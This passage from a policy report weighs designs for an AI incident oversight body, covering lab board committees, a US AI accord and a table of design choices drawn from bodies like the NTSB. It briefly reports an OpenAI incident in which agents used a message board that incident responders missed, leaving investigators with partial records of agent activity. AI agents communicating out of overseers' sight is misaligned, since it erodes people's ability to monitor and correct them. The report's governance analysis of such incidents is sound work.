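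Regularly sending the auditor's findings to a director makes that director harder to leave out. This could fix a weakness seen at OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incident response missed the significance of the agents' message board. At companies incorporated in Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, so a written report gives directors a personal reason to act.

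A board committee is not a joint assessment body, because it will see only its own company. If a contractor made the same mistake at three labs, no committee could notice the pattern. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two auditors could examine similar controls and reach different conclusions because they used different tests.

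The committee's independence is uncertain too. Directors owe their duties to the company, and the clause creating the committee doesn't define "independent". In 2024, OpenAI gave a board safety committee the power to delay model releases. The Hugging Face break-in happened two years later during an internal test, when there was no release to delay. A committee would be more useful if the most dangerous tests also needed its approval.

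The companies could connect the committees to a joint body without waiting for Congress. Each committee could agree to send the body its auditor's reports on serious incidents and to answer the body's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The accord does not require any of this. However, its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and they accepted that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

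### Choosing the powers

For serious incidents, a statutory board looks like the best of the four models, because it could demand records from an unwilling lab and would be harder for a new president to close. It would still need help from the others. An industry institute could spread lessons between labs and check that they had applied them, outside evaluators could supply skills the board lacked, and a unit near the president could handle the first hours of an emergency. Until Congress acts, labs could grant some of the same powers by contract, though a lab that regretted signing might pay damages rather than hand over its logs.

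The body's founders will face the choices below, whoever runs it. The last column rates the evidence from older fields, because no AI body has tested any of these features for long.

| Design choice | Case for | Case against | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to records and internal models | The investigators at OpenAI had about 30% of the agents' activity until they showed how much was missing | Court fights can take years, and a store of labs' secrets attracts spies | Strong that missing records distort findings; moderate that legal powers fix this |
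| Independence from labs and regulators | The NTSB can criticise the FAA, and critics think FINRA is lenient towards the firms that fund it | Few people understand advanced agents and have no ties to a lab | Moderate |
| Secure funding for several years | The Chemical Safety Board has faced repeated proposals to close it | A body that does poor work would also survive longer | Moderate that insecurity does harm; weak on which source of money is best |
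| A named recipient for each recommendation | Microsoft answered for its own 16 recommendations, while nobody was responsible for most of the advice on Log4j | A fault shared by several labs may have no single owner | Moderate, but from few cases |
| A duty to reply | The Transportation Secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days and give reasons for a refusal | A recipient can reply promptly and then delay for years | Strong that it makes refusals visible; weak that it changes decisions |
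| Publication | Microsoft corrected a false account after a board questioned it, and the 2007 Iran estimate constrained a president who disliked it | INPO's confidential ratings may encourage candour, and technical details can help attackers | Moderate on both sides, which favours publishing conclusions and withholding some details |
| Protection from those judged | Russia's vetoes closed the Syria mechanism, and officials dismissed intelligence leaders after an unwelcome assessment | Assessors whom nobody can remove may become careless or biased | Strong that retaliation is a risk; weak on which protection works best |
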